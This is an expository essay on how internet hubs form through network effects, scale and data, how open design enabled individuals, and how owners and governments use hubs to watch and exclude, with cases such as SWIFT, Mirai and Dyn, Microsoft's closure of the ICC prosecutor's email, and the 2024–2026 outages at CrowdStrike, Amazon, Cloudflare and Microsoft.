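A platform with a large lead has little to gain from interoperability. Nottingham observes that some large websites secured legal prohibitions against it, which raised their users' switching costs. A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend to change provider. If leaving B means losing $10 worth of photographs and contacts, and A is worth 40 cents a month more, moving to A takes 25 months to pay off. B's members may therefore stay, which slows the market's tipping towards A. But newcomers have nothing to lose, so they still choose A. Once A dominates, its own users' switching costs protect it from a better rival.

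The example assumes that people value all members equally, but most care more about the people they know, so different platforms can dominate in different countries or age groups. A larger membership can also bring more unwanted messages, and beyond some size these may cancel the benefit of having one more person to write to.

*An economic perspective on Internet centrality* (2023), an opinion piece from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, agrees that network effects need not produce a single winner, but adds that investors push in that direction. Venture capital firms look for companies that could become monopolies and fund their early growth, because a monopoly can charge far more than its costs. In the example above, an investor who paid 40 people to join B at the start would have made it the leader. Some tipping that looks natural may therefore result from investors' spending.

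### Economies of scale, data and security

A service can also become a hub because its cost per user falls as it grows. Suppose a service costs $100 million a year to develop and maintain, plus 10 cents for each user. With a million users it costs about $100 per user, and with 100 million it costs $1.10. A small competitor with equally good software could not match the price. APNIC notes that older industries had to assemble large workforces to grow, whereas a digital service can add customers at little extra cost.

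Distance adds to the fixed cost. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a service that must respond quickly everywhere needs machines near its users on every continent. Arkko and Trammell think only the largest providers can build such a network. This helps explain the size of content delivery companies, which can serve a page for a fraction of what the site's owner would pay to do it alone.

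Economies of scale alone usually leave room for several large suppliers, because the savings shrink as a supplier grows. If growing from one billion users to two billion reduces the cost per user only from 20 cents to 15, a slightly better service could make up for the difference. Small firms can also rent what they cannot afford to build. A two-person company can serve users worldwide from a cloud provider's machines, although this makes the provider a larger hub at the layer below.

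Data can strengthen a leader in a similar way. A search engine records which results people choose, uses this to improve its rankings, and so attracts more searches. One person's searches improve the results for strangers, so the service doesn't need its users to communicate with each other, as a telephone network does. APNIC quotes Peter Norvig, a senior Google researcher, as saying in 2011 that Google had more data than its rivals but not better algorithms.

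This advantage also has limits. The error in a simple statistical estimate falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data makes it only ten times as accurate. For common searches, a smaller company may already have enough data that users would not notice the difference. The larger company keeps its advantage for longer on rare searches. Data can be copied without being used up, so a law or contract requiring the leader to share it could weaken the feedback. Without such a requirement, as Nottingham points out, the leader can keep improving its service while denying the data to others.

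Security also pushes small operators towards large ones. In a denial-of-service attack, many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. If each of 1,000 sites bought enough capacity to survive a large attack alone, most of it would sit idle. If attackers rarely target more than five of the sites at once, a shared provider can protect them all with about five times the capacity that one site needs, which is 99.5 per cent less than the sites would need separately. To do this, the provider must stand between each site and its readers, where it can also observe or refuse them.

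A provider shared by many sites becomes a target. In 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, one of the largest suppliers of name servers, with traffic and caused outages at sites that relied on it. A site can reduce this risk by using name servers from two companies, if it is willing to pay for and manage both.

Protecting users' privacy can also increase concentration. Arkko and Trammell describe how browsers began to encrypt DNS lookups. Browsers mostly sent the encrypted lookups to a few worldwide resolvers, such as those of Cloudflare and Google, instead of the many resolvers run by access providers. Fewer outsiders could see an individual's lookups, but a few companies could see the lookups of far more people. Access providers can slow this shift by supporting encrypted lookups on their own resolvers.

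### Functions that need a common register

Some hubs exist because a function would not work without them. Internet addresses and domain names, for example, each need a single agreed record. This need does not depend on age, popularity or cost, so a naming system with a hundred users has it as much as one with six billion.

Competition and differing tastes cannot remove this kind of hub, because two competing registers could give the same name to different people. Designers can instead limit what the register does, as they did with the root of the domain name system, which leaves the names of individual websites to other organisations.

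Who supervises the register then matters more than how many machines it runs on. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which oversees the root, includes representatives of governments, network operators and users. Some critics reject its authority and would prefer a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. A blockchain spreads the work of keeping the record, but everyone still has to accept the same one. Nottingham gives the example of Ethereum, a large blockchain that changed its method of agreeing on new entries to use less energy. The change was popular, but it needed central coordination.

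Before two people can chat online, their devices must find each other. A third party usually helps them do this, and so learns who is talking to whom. After that, the devices can communicate directly, so the third party need not carry or see the messages.

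## How networks give individuals new capabilities

Once two devices have found each other, the network only has to carry their messages, whether their owners are chatting, playing chess or trading photographs. The internet's designers left most functions to the machines at its edges, largely for engineering reasons, and much of what individuals can do online depends on that choice.

### The end-to-end argument

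*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the classic statement of those reasons. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another without errors. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries the packets, and the second computer reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. Either disk can fail, the software at either end can malfunction, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either computer can crash during the transfer.

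A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these risks, so a careful program would still have to check the whole file at the end. It can use a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. The second computer reads its copy back from the disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to the first computer, which starts the transfer again if the two numbers differ. This check catches errors wherever they arose. The general argument is that the network cannot perform a function correctly if doing so requires information that only the programs at the ends have. A partial version inside the network can at most improve performance.

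Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that their data was safe because their network checked it on each hop between machines. But one machine was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million while it held the data in memory, between the checks. These errors corrupted the source code of an operating system, and its owners had to compare their files with old printed listings.

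Better performance can still justify handling some errors within the network. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, a 100-packet file arrives intact 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-packet file less than 1 per cent of the time. In a phone call, though, waiting for the network to resend a lost fragment is worse than losing it, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. For a recorded message, accuracy matters but delay hardly does. A network built around either use would serve the other badly, and its builders often don't know what people will later want to run on it.

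Clark later worked with Marjory Blumenthal to connect this argument to freedom, which it had not addressed. A network that offers only a general service can carry a new application without anyone changing the network. As Clark and Blumenthal (2000) point out in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, this lets users install new software and run whatever they choose. Tim Berners-Lee could launch the web with one program for servers and another for readers, without any network operator's approval. In *The End of the Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2009) contrasts this openness with CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL, the "gated-community networks" on which established companies had bet.

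The internet never followed the principle completely. In *Designed for Change*, Bennett (2009) disputes the popular view that the network is a "dumb pipe" and finds a great deal of intelligence in its core. Clark and Blumenthal had already seen several pressures to add more, including junk email, video that needed a steady flow of data, governments that wanted wiretaps, and users who struggled to maintain their own software. According to Stanford Law School, firewalls and similar equipment have since made it almost impossible to introduce new transport protocols, the rules by which machines exchange packets.

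The argument also doesn't limit how large an end can be. A company's data centre is an end, just like the teacher's laptop. A network can therefore leave its users free to run anything while most of them choose to run programs on a few companies' machines.

### Cheap copies and adaptable machines

Copying over such a network costs very little. Printing her council notes and mailing them to 10,000 readers at a dollar a copy would cost the teacher $10,000. As a one-megabyte web page, the same notes would use ten gigabytes of traffic, which a hosting plan for a few dollars a month would normally cover. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, sees this as reversing a pattern of more than 150 years. Printing presses, film equipment and broadcasting systems were so expensive that their cost largely determined who could produce news and culture. Once cheap home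 computers could do much of the same work, human creativity became the main scarce resource.

The computers also had to be open to uses that their makers had not planned. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, calls a technology generative if large and varied groups of people can produce new things with it, unprompted and without coordinating. He judges this by how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks it can adapt to, how easily people can master it and how easily they can get it. An aeroplane saves a great deal of effort but is expensive, hard to fly and of little use except for transport. Paper is cheap, and a small child can learn to use it. Cars fall in between, partly because a government can revoke a driver's licence. Zittrain found it hard at the time to name anything more generative than a personal computer connected to the internet.

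By this standard, it matters little whether the public can see or change a system's own code. Microsoft keeps the Windows source code private, but anyone can write and distribute Windows programs without Microsoft's approval. People whose needs no company had noticed could therefore write programs, as could companies that had studied the market. Offices once bought dedicated word-processing machines, but ordinary computers running word-processing software replaced them.

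A computer that runs anyone's program will also run a virus. Zittrain predicted that users tired of security problems would turn to devices whose makers decide what runs on them. Apple introduced the iPhone the following year and has reviewed every program in its App Store since the store opened in 2008. *Dr. Generative* (2010), a review of Zittrain's later book, uses the iPhone and the Apple II, an open home computer from 1977, to argue that no system can be generative at every level and for every user. The Internet Governance Project objects more fundamentally that generativity is an outcome of politics, economics and history, and that designers cannot simply build it in. Windows gives this objection some support, because Microsoft could have required approval for every program on the same hardware, and its decision not to was as much commercial as technical.

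### Production by volunteers

An open machine lets one person write a program, but an operating system takes far more people. Richard Stallman began the GNU project in 1984 to produce a free operating system. In 1991 Linus Torvalds started Linux, a kernel (the central part of an operating system). Volunteers contributed to both, and together they became a serious rival to commercial systems.

Economists found free software hard to explain. Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as negotiating and enforcing contracts. When these costs are high enough, it is cheaper to employ people and tell them what to do. But most people who wrote free software were following neither market prices nor a manager's instructions.

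Benkler argues that people usually know their own skills and interests better than a manager does. If anyone may work on anything, people can find the tasks that suit them without a contract. He expects this to work when a project divides into parts that people can complete separately, most of those parts are small, and combining the good contributions and rejecting the bad ones takes little effort. In one of his examples, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in sessions of about five minutes. If 20,000 people give five minutes each, they contribute 1,667 hours, or roughly ten months of one person's full-time work, and none of them needs much motivation. Novels are less suitable, because readers notice when the parts don't fit together.

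Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, meets these conditions well. Its articles are largely separate, correcting a date takes a minute, and a reader can undo vandalism about as quickly as someone can commit it. Zittrain also credits Wikipedia's social customs, which encourage readers to help build it.

Both projects still have some central control. Torvalds and the maintainers he trusts decide which changes enter the official Linux kernel. Wikipedia's administrators can lock pages and block editors, and one foundation runs its servers. Benkler accepts that combining contributions sometimes requires a hierarchy. But these hierarchies have less power than an employer or a platform, because contributors who object can copy the work and leave. In 2002 many contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia did so and set up a rival encyclopedia because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising.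 They could copy the articles but could not take the name or most future readers.

Benkler did not expect volunteers to replace companies. The two have largely merged in Linux, since companies such as Intel and Google now pay many of the people who write it.

### Renting what a small team cannot build

When Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012, the photo-sharing service had 13 employees and about 30 million users. It ran on servers rented from Amazon, and until that month people could get the app only through Apple's App Store. Amazon's worldwide network of data centres and Apple's shop on every user's phone let a small team reach millions of people with infrastructure it could not have built itself.

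Renting servers helps most when demand is uneven. Suppose a team's service needs 200 servers for two days a month and 10 for the other 28. It would use 16,320 server-hours a month, about 11 per cent of the 144,000 that 200 purchased servers would provide. Renting could therefore cost several times as much per server-hour as owning and still be cheaper overall. The team also doesn't have to predict how popular the service will be.

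Code repositories save a small team work in a similar way. On GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, developers publish code that others can build into their own programs, so a new company may write only a small part of the software it runs. Developers usually keep a full copy of a project and its history on their own computers, so a developer whose GitHub account was closed would still have the code, but could lose the discussions attached to it and the address where others look for it.

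The dependence is greater with an app store. Apple decides whether to admit an app, takes a commission of up to 30 per cent on many sales, and can remove the app later. A small developer has to accept these terms or give up most iPhone users. Small teams therefore get much of their capability from a hub that can also withdraw it.

### Who gained

Before cloud hosting and app stores, the software industry was easy to enter and small firms were common. In 2004, according to figures Zittrain cites, more than half of America's 23,311 software companies employed only two to four people. But fewer than 50 companies, the 0.2 per cent with more than 5,000 employees, took about two thirds of the industry's revenue.

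Users may have gained less than programmers. The free software movement set out to give computer users control over their machines, but Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that it freed developers instead. By his account, users in the first decades of computing were often research laboratories that wrote or modified their own programs, and manufacturers commonly supplied the source code. University laboratories could license the Unix operating system for between $150 and $800 and adapt it to their work. Access to the code gave these users practical freedom, but it gives little direct control to people who cannot program.

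People who can't program do benefit indirectly from free software. They can use a free browser, or switch to a version from which someone else has removed an unwelcome feature. But many programs now run on a company's servers. A social network company can build its service from free software and modify the code, while its users never receive a copy. Kelkar's claim is therefore strongest for online services and weaker for programs that people install themselves.

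### Speaking and being heard

Many people expected the internet to give everyone an equal voice. In a 1997 decision mentioned in WNYC Studios' *Digital Delusion*, the U.S. Supreme Court said anyone with a phone line could become "a town crier" whose voice carried farther than it could from any soapbox. The political scientist Matthew Hindman tested this expectation by measuring what people read as well as what they published.

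For *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), Hindman mapped the links among about three million web pages and examined data on visits. A small set of sites dominated each political topic. Only a few dozen political bloggers were widely read, and Slee (2010) reports in a review of the book that they were overwhelmingly well-educated white male professionals. Surveys that Hindman (2008) cites in *What Is the Online Public Sphere Good For?* suggested that 12 million Americans kept a blog and that about a tenth of those blogs were mainly about politics. So roughly 1.2 million people were publishing their political views, nearly all to small audiences.

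Even an equal division of readers would not have given each blogger a large audience. If 12 million readers had each followed five political blogs, 1.2 million bloggers would have averaged 50 readers each. Cheap publishing increases the number of writers much faster than the time people have to read.

Hindman found that the top ten or twenty news outlets had a larger share of the audience online than in print, but the very smallest had also gained a substantial share. Medium-sized outlets, especially local ones, lost share.

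In a later book, *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler is more hopeful. He argues that a small blog can be well known among people interested in its subject, and that larger blogs may bring its important posts to a wide audience by linking to them. Hindman calls this the "trickle-up theory" and doubts that it makes debate inclusive, though he accepts that it sometimes works. The 2006 scandal over emails that Congressman Mark Foley had sent to a former page, a teenage assistant in Congress, seems to have started on an obscure blog. Such successes are easy to find because they became news, but nobody knows how many equally good posts went unnoticed.

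Some critics replied that Hindman's data were already out of date and that the internet would spread attention more evenly as it matured. Later figures don't support them. Hindman's *The Internet Trap* (2018) reports that four companies received a third of all web visits and that Google and Facebook took more than 73 per cent of American digital advertising in mid-2016. Small differences in quality can greatly affect a site's audience, and few individuals can afford the engineering needed to make pages load half a second faster. When Google showed some users 25 or 30 search results instead of 10, the pages took about half a second longer to load, and within a month searches in the 30-result group had fallen by more than a fifth.

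The large companies also direct readers to everyone else. CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019) reported that Google supplied nearly half of news sites' visits from outside sources. An unknown person can still reach millions when a platform recommends her video, but she has little say in whether that happens. The internet has enabled far more people to publish, but the ability to reach a large audience is still scarce and often depends on a hub.

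### Mirai and Dyn

An attacker can take control of many devices without persuading their owners to help. In 2016 three American men created Mirai, a botnet, which is a large group of devices that someone has infected and controls remotely. They were all 21 or younger when they pleaded guilty the following year. Most of the devices were household equipment such as routers and security cameras, and their owners had no part in the scheme.

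*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at between 200,000 and 300,000, and reached 600,000 at its peak. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* dates the peak to the end of November 2016, but Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* dates it to September, so Mirai may not have been at its peak during its best-known attack. In September, attackers using Mirai flooded the French hosting company OVH with more than a terabit of data per second, then the largest such attack on public record.

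At the end of that month the creators published Mirai's code, and other people soon ran their own versions. On 21 October one or more of them attacked Dyn, the supplier of name servers. Many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other major sites for hours, even though the sites' own machines were working. The attackers were probably targeting Sony's PlayStation gaming network, which used Dyn. One of those responsible, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in 2020.

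The attack on Dyn depended on both widespread capability and a hub. Mirai could be copied freely, so people who might not have been able to write it could still use it, and so many sites relied on Dyn that an attack on one company affected them all. If each site had run its own name servers, the attackers would have had to divide their traffic among many targets, and those who wanted to disrupt a gaming network would probably not have disrupted Twitter as well.

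The devices in the Mirai botnet were mostly appliances with fixed functions, which Zittrain had expected people to choose over open computers because of security fears. The owner of an infected camera could do little with it except film, and she probably would not have noticed that it was also being used to attack somebody.

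## How owners and governments use hubs to watch and exclude

The attackers who flooded Dyn disrupted many of its customers at once. Dyn's own staff could have cut off any single customer by deleting that customer's DNS records, and a court could have ordered them to. Anyone who acts through a hub's owner can choose a target and leave everyone else's service running.

Owners sometimes exclude people on their own initiative. In August 2017 Cloudflare stopped serving the Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website, and attackers soon knocked the unprotected site offline. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told his staff that he made the decision because he woke up in a bad mood, and that nobody should have that power. But owners watch people far more often than they exclude them. Google and Facebook record what their users search for and read to sell advertising, and governments can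 demand copies of those records.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments came to use hubs that businesses had built for other purposes. Many scholars had expected global trade and communication to spread power out. They reasoned that when two countries depend on each other, each can hurt the other, so neither gains much from trying. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but expected its advantage to shrink as other countries built more connections among themselves.

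Farrell and Newman start from the opposite premise, that global networks grow unevenly. Preferential attachment, network effects and economies of scale leave most users relying on a few hubs, and a user who wants to leave has to persuade many others to move too. The dispute over scale-free networks hardly affects their argument, which holds whether the links follow a power law or a log-normal distribution.

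Every hub has machines in a particular country and an owner who is subject to particular courts. Most of the important hubs are in the United States and a few other rich economies, which led the relevant industries when the networks formed. A government with authority over a hub can reach traffic between two foreign countries, even if neither deals directly with that government.

The government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman contrast the United States, where the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions, with the European Union, which has no equivalent office and needs its member states to agree unanimously on formal sanctions. Privacy law or domestic opposition can also stop a government from using a hub it could otherwise reach.

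A state that meets these conditions can benefit in two ways. Farrell and Newman defined the terms "panopticon effect" and "chokepoint effect" for states, and Nottingham later applied them to anyone who runs a hub. The panopticon effect is a state's ability to obtain the information that passes through a hub it has physical access to or legal authority over. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is a state's capacity to "limit or penalize use of hubs by third parties". "Penalize" covers cases where a state leaves a connection working but punishes anyone who uses it to deal with the target.

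Excluding a country from a hub differs from ordinary economic pressure. If a country closes its own market to Iran, Iran can still sell elsewhere, but a country that can close a payment hub to Iran can obstruct its trade with everybody. The argument applies less well to crude oil, because that market has so many buyers and sellers that nobody can control it from a single point. It also applies to networks that aren't digital. Before the First World War, Britain dominated shipping insurance, trade finance and the telegraph cables, and planned to use that position to wreck its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

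Watching and excluding can also conflict, because a government that excludes a bank from a hub can no longer read the messages the bank would have sent there.

### SWIFT

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) carries instructions between banks. When a company in Milan pays a supplier in Dubai, its bank sends a SWIFT message that identifies the payer, the recipient and the amount. The money moves separately, through accounts banks hold with one another. Without a trusted message, the receiving bank cannot easily tell whether the instruction is genuine.

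Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 partly to avoid depending on a competitor's hub. First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was promoting its own messaging system. SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels, served about 500 firms in 22 countries when it began carrying messages in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. After SWIFT refused to admit the French post office, the European Commission concluded in 1997 that it held a monopoly and had to accept a wider range of members, which increased the number of institutions that depended on it.

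An international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records in 1992. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, as a telephone company does. It resisted such requests until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the U.S. Treasury issued legally binding subpoenas for its data. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money, in a programme that *The New York Times* revealed in 2006.

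At the end of 2009, SWIFT stopped storing messages between European banks on servers in the United States. The Treasury then needed European consent to see them, and the European Parliament rejected the first agreement. According to Farrell and Newman, the American government sent its most senior officials to defend the programme, and most European governments quietly approved of it as long as they received some of the findings. Europe could now refuse access, and it used this power to bargain for a share of the findings.

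SWIFT first served as a chokepoint against Iran, where 19 banks and 25 other institutions used it in 2010. In early 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme, and a Senate committee approved draft legislation that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. The European Union, which had its own concerns about the programme, banned messaging services for Iranian banks under EU sanctions in March, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

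Farrell and Newman argue that neither side could easily have done this alone, because the Union might not have acted without American pressure, and the United States would have struggled against united European opposition while SWIFT was based in Belgium. Events in 2018 only partly support this argument. When the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened new sanctions, the Union objected, but SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Most of the banks that own SWIFT need access to dollars, so an American threat can be effective even when the hub's own government disagrees.

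The two governments agreed again in 2022. On 2 March, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. It spared Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, because European countries were still paying for Russian oil and gas through them. Sberbank lost its connection that June.

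It is hard to say how much damage excluding the banks did, because Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, while high energy prices brought Russia a great deal of income. The Russian economy shrank less in 2022 than most forecasters had expected, and the war continued. The choice of banks shows that exclusion also hurts the countries that impose it, since they protected the connections they were using themselves.

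### Why the United States watched the internet but rarely closed it

The internet has many more hubs than international payments do, but a large share of them are American. Farrell and Newman point to cloud data centres, exchange points and the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media. They also cite an estimate that 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents travels through roughly 300 cables.

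In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, used these hubs. Under a programme called PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over non-Americans' records. The agency also obtained data from the main lines that AT&T and other companies operate, and from the places where undersea cables come ashore. It tapped the links between Google's data centres without Google's knowledge. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us". European governments spied too, but because they had fewer hubs on their territory, they relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

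Google responded by encrypting the links between its data centres, which makes tapping the cables much less useful. This encryption does not protect against a legal demand for records, because Google can read the data it stores. The government can therefore use its authority over Google to get data that it would not get from the cables alone.

The United States made much less use of the internet to exclude people. Farrell and Newman give two reasons. Congress and successive presidents had committed to leaving online business largely unregulated, so the government had few means of making technology companies cut anyone off. The government also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American firms, and that other countries would impose their own controls if they saw the network as an American weapon. In 2009 an official asked Twitter to postpone maintenance during protests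 in Iran, and even this request was controversial. In 2016 the government gave up the ICANN contract that had given it an implicit veto over the root of the domain name system.

In finance, the United States and Europe together could both watch and exclude. On the internet, the United States could watch without its allies' consent but lacked the institutions to exclude. Farrell and Newman regard this difference as evidence that the size of a country's economy or army does not explain the pattern, since both were the same in the two cases. However, they studied only two cases and describe their study only as a test of whether the theory is plausible.

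Their explanation of American restraint also has a weakness. They note that sanctions law already applied to technology companies, and that the government wrote exceptions so these companies could keep serving people in Iran. The government therefore had at least one way to exclude people and chose not to use it fully, and it can reverse a choice much faster than it can build an institution. In September 2024, American sanctions began to bar companies from supplying certain business software and cloud services to Russian firms (Kabachynskyi, *Russian Users Face Digital Blackout as Sanctions Cut Off Key Services*). By the following year, Ortiz Freuler (2025) wrote in *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech* that governments which once worried mainly about surveillance now feared losing access. In June 2026, the American government went further and ordered Anthropic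 to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable AI models.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The case that did most to cause this fear concerned the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to him. Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, warned in *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) that Microsoft, one of the court's main technology suppliers, risked severe civil and criminal penalties if it kept working with the court.

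In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (*US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work*, republished by Africanews, 2025). Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection" and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. This is consistent with Khan losing his account, because the court's other staff kept theirs, but it does not establish who disconnected him.

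Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, answered that question when British MPs asked him about the case in February 2026. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said the decision was the ICC's, since every customer can switch its own users on and off. One MP objected that Khan would hardly have given up his account without the sanctions. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register.

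The sanctions were the reason the account was closed, whoever closed it. The American government ended a foreign official's access to his email by making it illegal to serve him. It did not run the service and, as far as anyone has shown, did not order Microsoft to close the account. This is the "penalize" form of the chokepoint effect, and it makes responsibility hard to establish because the government, the supplier and the customer can each blame another.

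The United States increased the pressure on 9 October 2026 by imposing sanctions on the whole court. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that these cut the court off from dollars, banks and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it. But the Treasury issued a licence the same day that lets American firms keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying a Dutch newspaper. The licence has no end date. If the report is right, the court can keep using American software only as long as the Treasury leaves the licence in place.

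Europe can also exclude companies in this way. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. To comply, the American company Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including email and office software. It restored them days later, while still discussing the matter with the Union, as Lawfare recounts. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis concludes, in an analysis summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum, that several jurisdictions now have something like a kill switch, often an indirect one.

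### How users and owners respond

Excluding some users from a hub gives others a reason to leave it. President Putin made this argument in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed removing Russia from SWIFT. He said that more and more countries were already setting up alternative payment systems, and that the Americans were cutting the branch they were sitting on. Russia's central bank started a domestic messaging service that year. By 2022 the service carried about a fifth of the country's internal bank messages, which helped payments inside Russia continue, but few foreign banks had joined. In 2024 the European Union barred EU banks operating outside Russia from connecting to the service.

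Europe's attempt to build an alternative was less successful. France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European firms could trade with Iran without using dollars or American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. The firms it was meant to help also did business in the United States and did not want to risk losing it. Farrell and Newman expect users to stay with a hub as long as leaving would hurt them more than staying. They agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that the main danger to American power is that allies might leave. Allies are the countries most able to build competing hubs, though so far they have had less reason than others to do so.

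That may be changing. One stated aim of the European Commission's June 2026 plans for technological independence was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez (2026) notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*. Dawn's *US cloud dominance risks European security* describes a think tank's report that rated 16 of 28 European countries, including Germany, Poland and Britain, as highly exposed to an American cut-off. These ratings measure how much a country would lose in a cut-off, not how likely one is.

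A single organisation can replace its American technology faster than a whole continent can. Khan changed his email provider, and in October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German government owns. The University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) treats this decision as an important break from American technology. The decision came a year before the sanctions on the whole court, so the United States had weakened its own leverage by using it first against one official. The court still had to pay for the switch, and the reported licence suggests that it had not yet stopped using American software altogether.

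Hub owners also have reasons to resist government orders to cut off customers. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would not stay in business for long if it willingly cut off its customers. Fortune reported that in April 2025 the company promised to fight any American order to halt its European data centres. That November, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025), Microsoft agreed that SAP, a German software company, would keep Microsoft's services running for government customers of SAP's Delos Cloud even under sanctions.

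These promises offer some protection, because a company that fights an order in court can delay it and make it embarrassing. SWIFT resisted requests for its data for most of a decade, but it gave in once the American government had a binding legal demand and a strong reason to insist. Microsoft would face the same penalties as any other American firm if it lost its case. An owner's interests therefore protect better against casual use of a hub than against a determined government.

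### When hubs fail by accident

Hubs can also fail by accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program check a twenty-first input when it had received only twenty, so the program read the wrong part of memory and Windows crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already failed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

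The Amazon Web Services failure of 20 October 2025 began in Northern Virginia with the address records for a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Two copies of a program that automatically updates these records got out of sync. One replaced the current records with an old set, and the other then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the database with no address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the services that depended on the database took about 15 hours to recover fully. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports about over 3,500 companies.

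On 18 November 2025, a change to a database at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that helps identify automated visitors. Cloudflare's system sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. X, ChatGPT and many other sites returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, so even the owner of a hub may not know immediately why it failed.

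All three companies had many duplicate machines, but the same error reached every machine or disabled something the machines shared. Unlike sanctions, which name their target and can last for years, these failures affected customers indiscriminately, and the companies tried to end them as fast as they could because they were losing money and goodwill.

After a breakdown, people often propose remedies that address exclusion instead. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 13 November 2026, and the company blamed a dormant software defect, made worse by heavy traffic and reduced server capacity (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, 2026). The same day, Chi Onwurah, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, said the outage showed the country's dependence on a few American suppliers and its need for "digital sovereignty"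 (Science and Technology Committee, *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages*, 2026). A British supplier would be less exposed to American sanctions, but its software could contain the same kind of defect. Using two American suppliers gives a customer some protection if either breaks down, but the same sanctions could cut off both.

Being able to work without the supplier helps in both situations. Parliament lost email that day until as late as 18:00, but its contingency arrangements allowed business in the Commons chamber to proceed, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026). Microsoft sells a version of its cloud software, Azure Local, that can run some tasks on a customer's own machines while disconnected. Azure Local would easily cover an outage of a few hours, but it would help less against lasting sanctions, which could also stop the supplier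 from providing maintenance and security updates.

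## What decentralization changes, and where control reappears

A customer who replaces an American supplier with a European one still depends on a supplier. Many engineers have hoped to avoid that dependence by designing services that no single organisation runs. In RFC 9518, Nottingham argues that such designs may be necessary to prevent centralization but are not sufficient, because centralization often has economic or legal causes that technical standards cannot control.

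He examines federation, distributed consensus, and governance by a body that represents the affected parties. Each has been used long enough to compare its results with his claim.

### Email and the fight against spam

In a federated service, independently run servers work together. Email is the most successful example. Anyone can set up a mail server and exchange messages with other servers, and a user who dislikes her provider can switch to another and still reach the same people.

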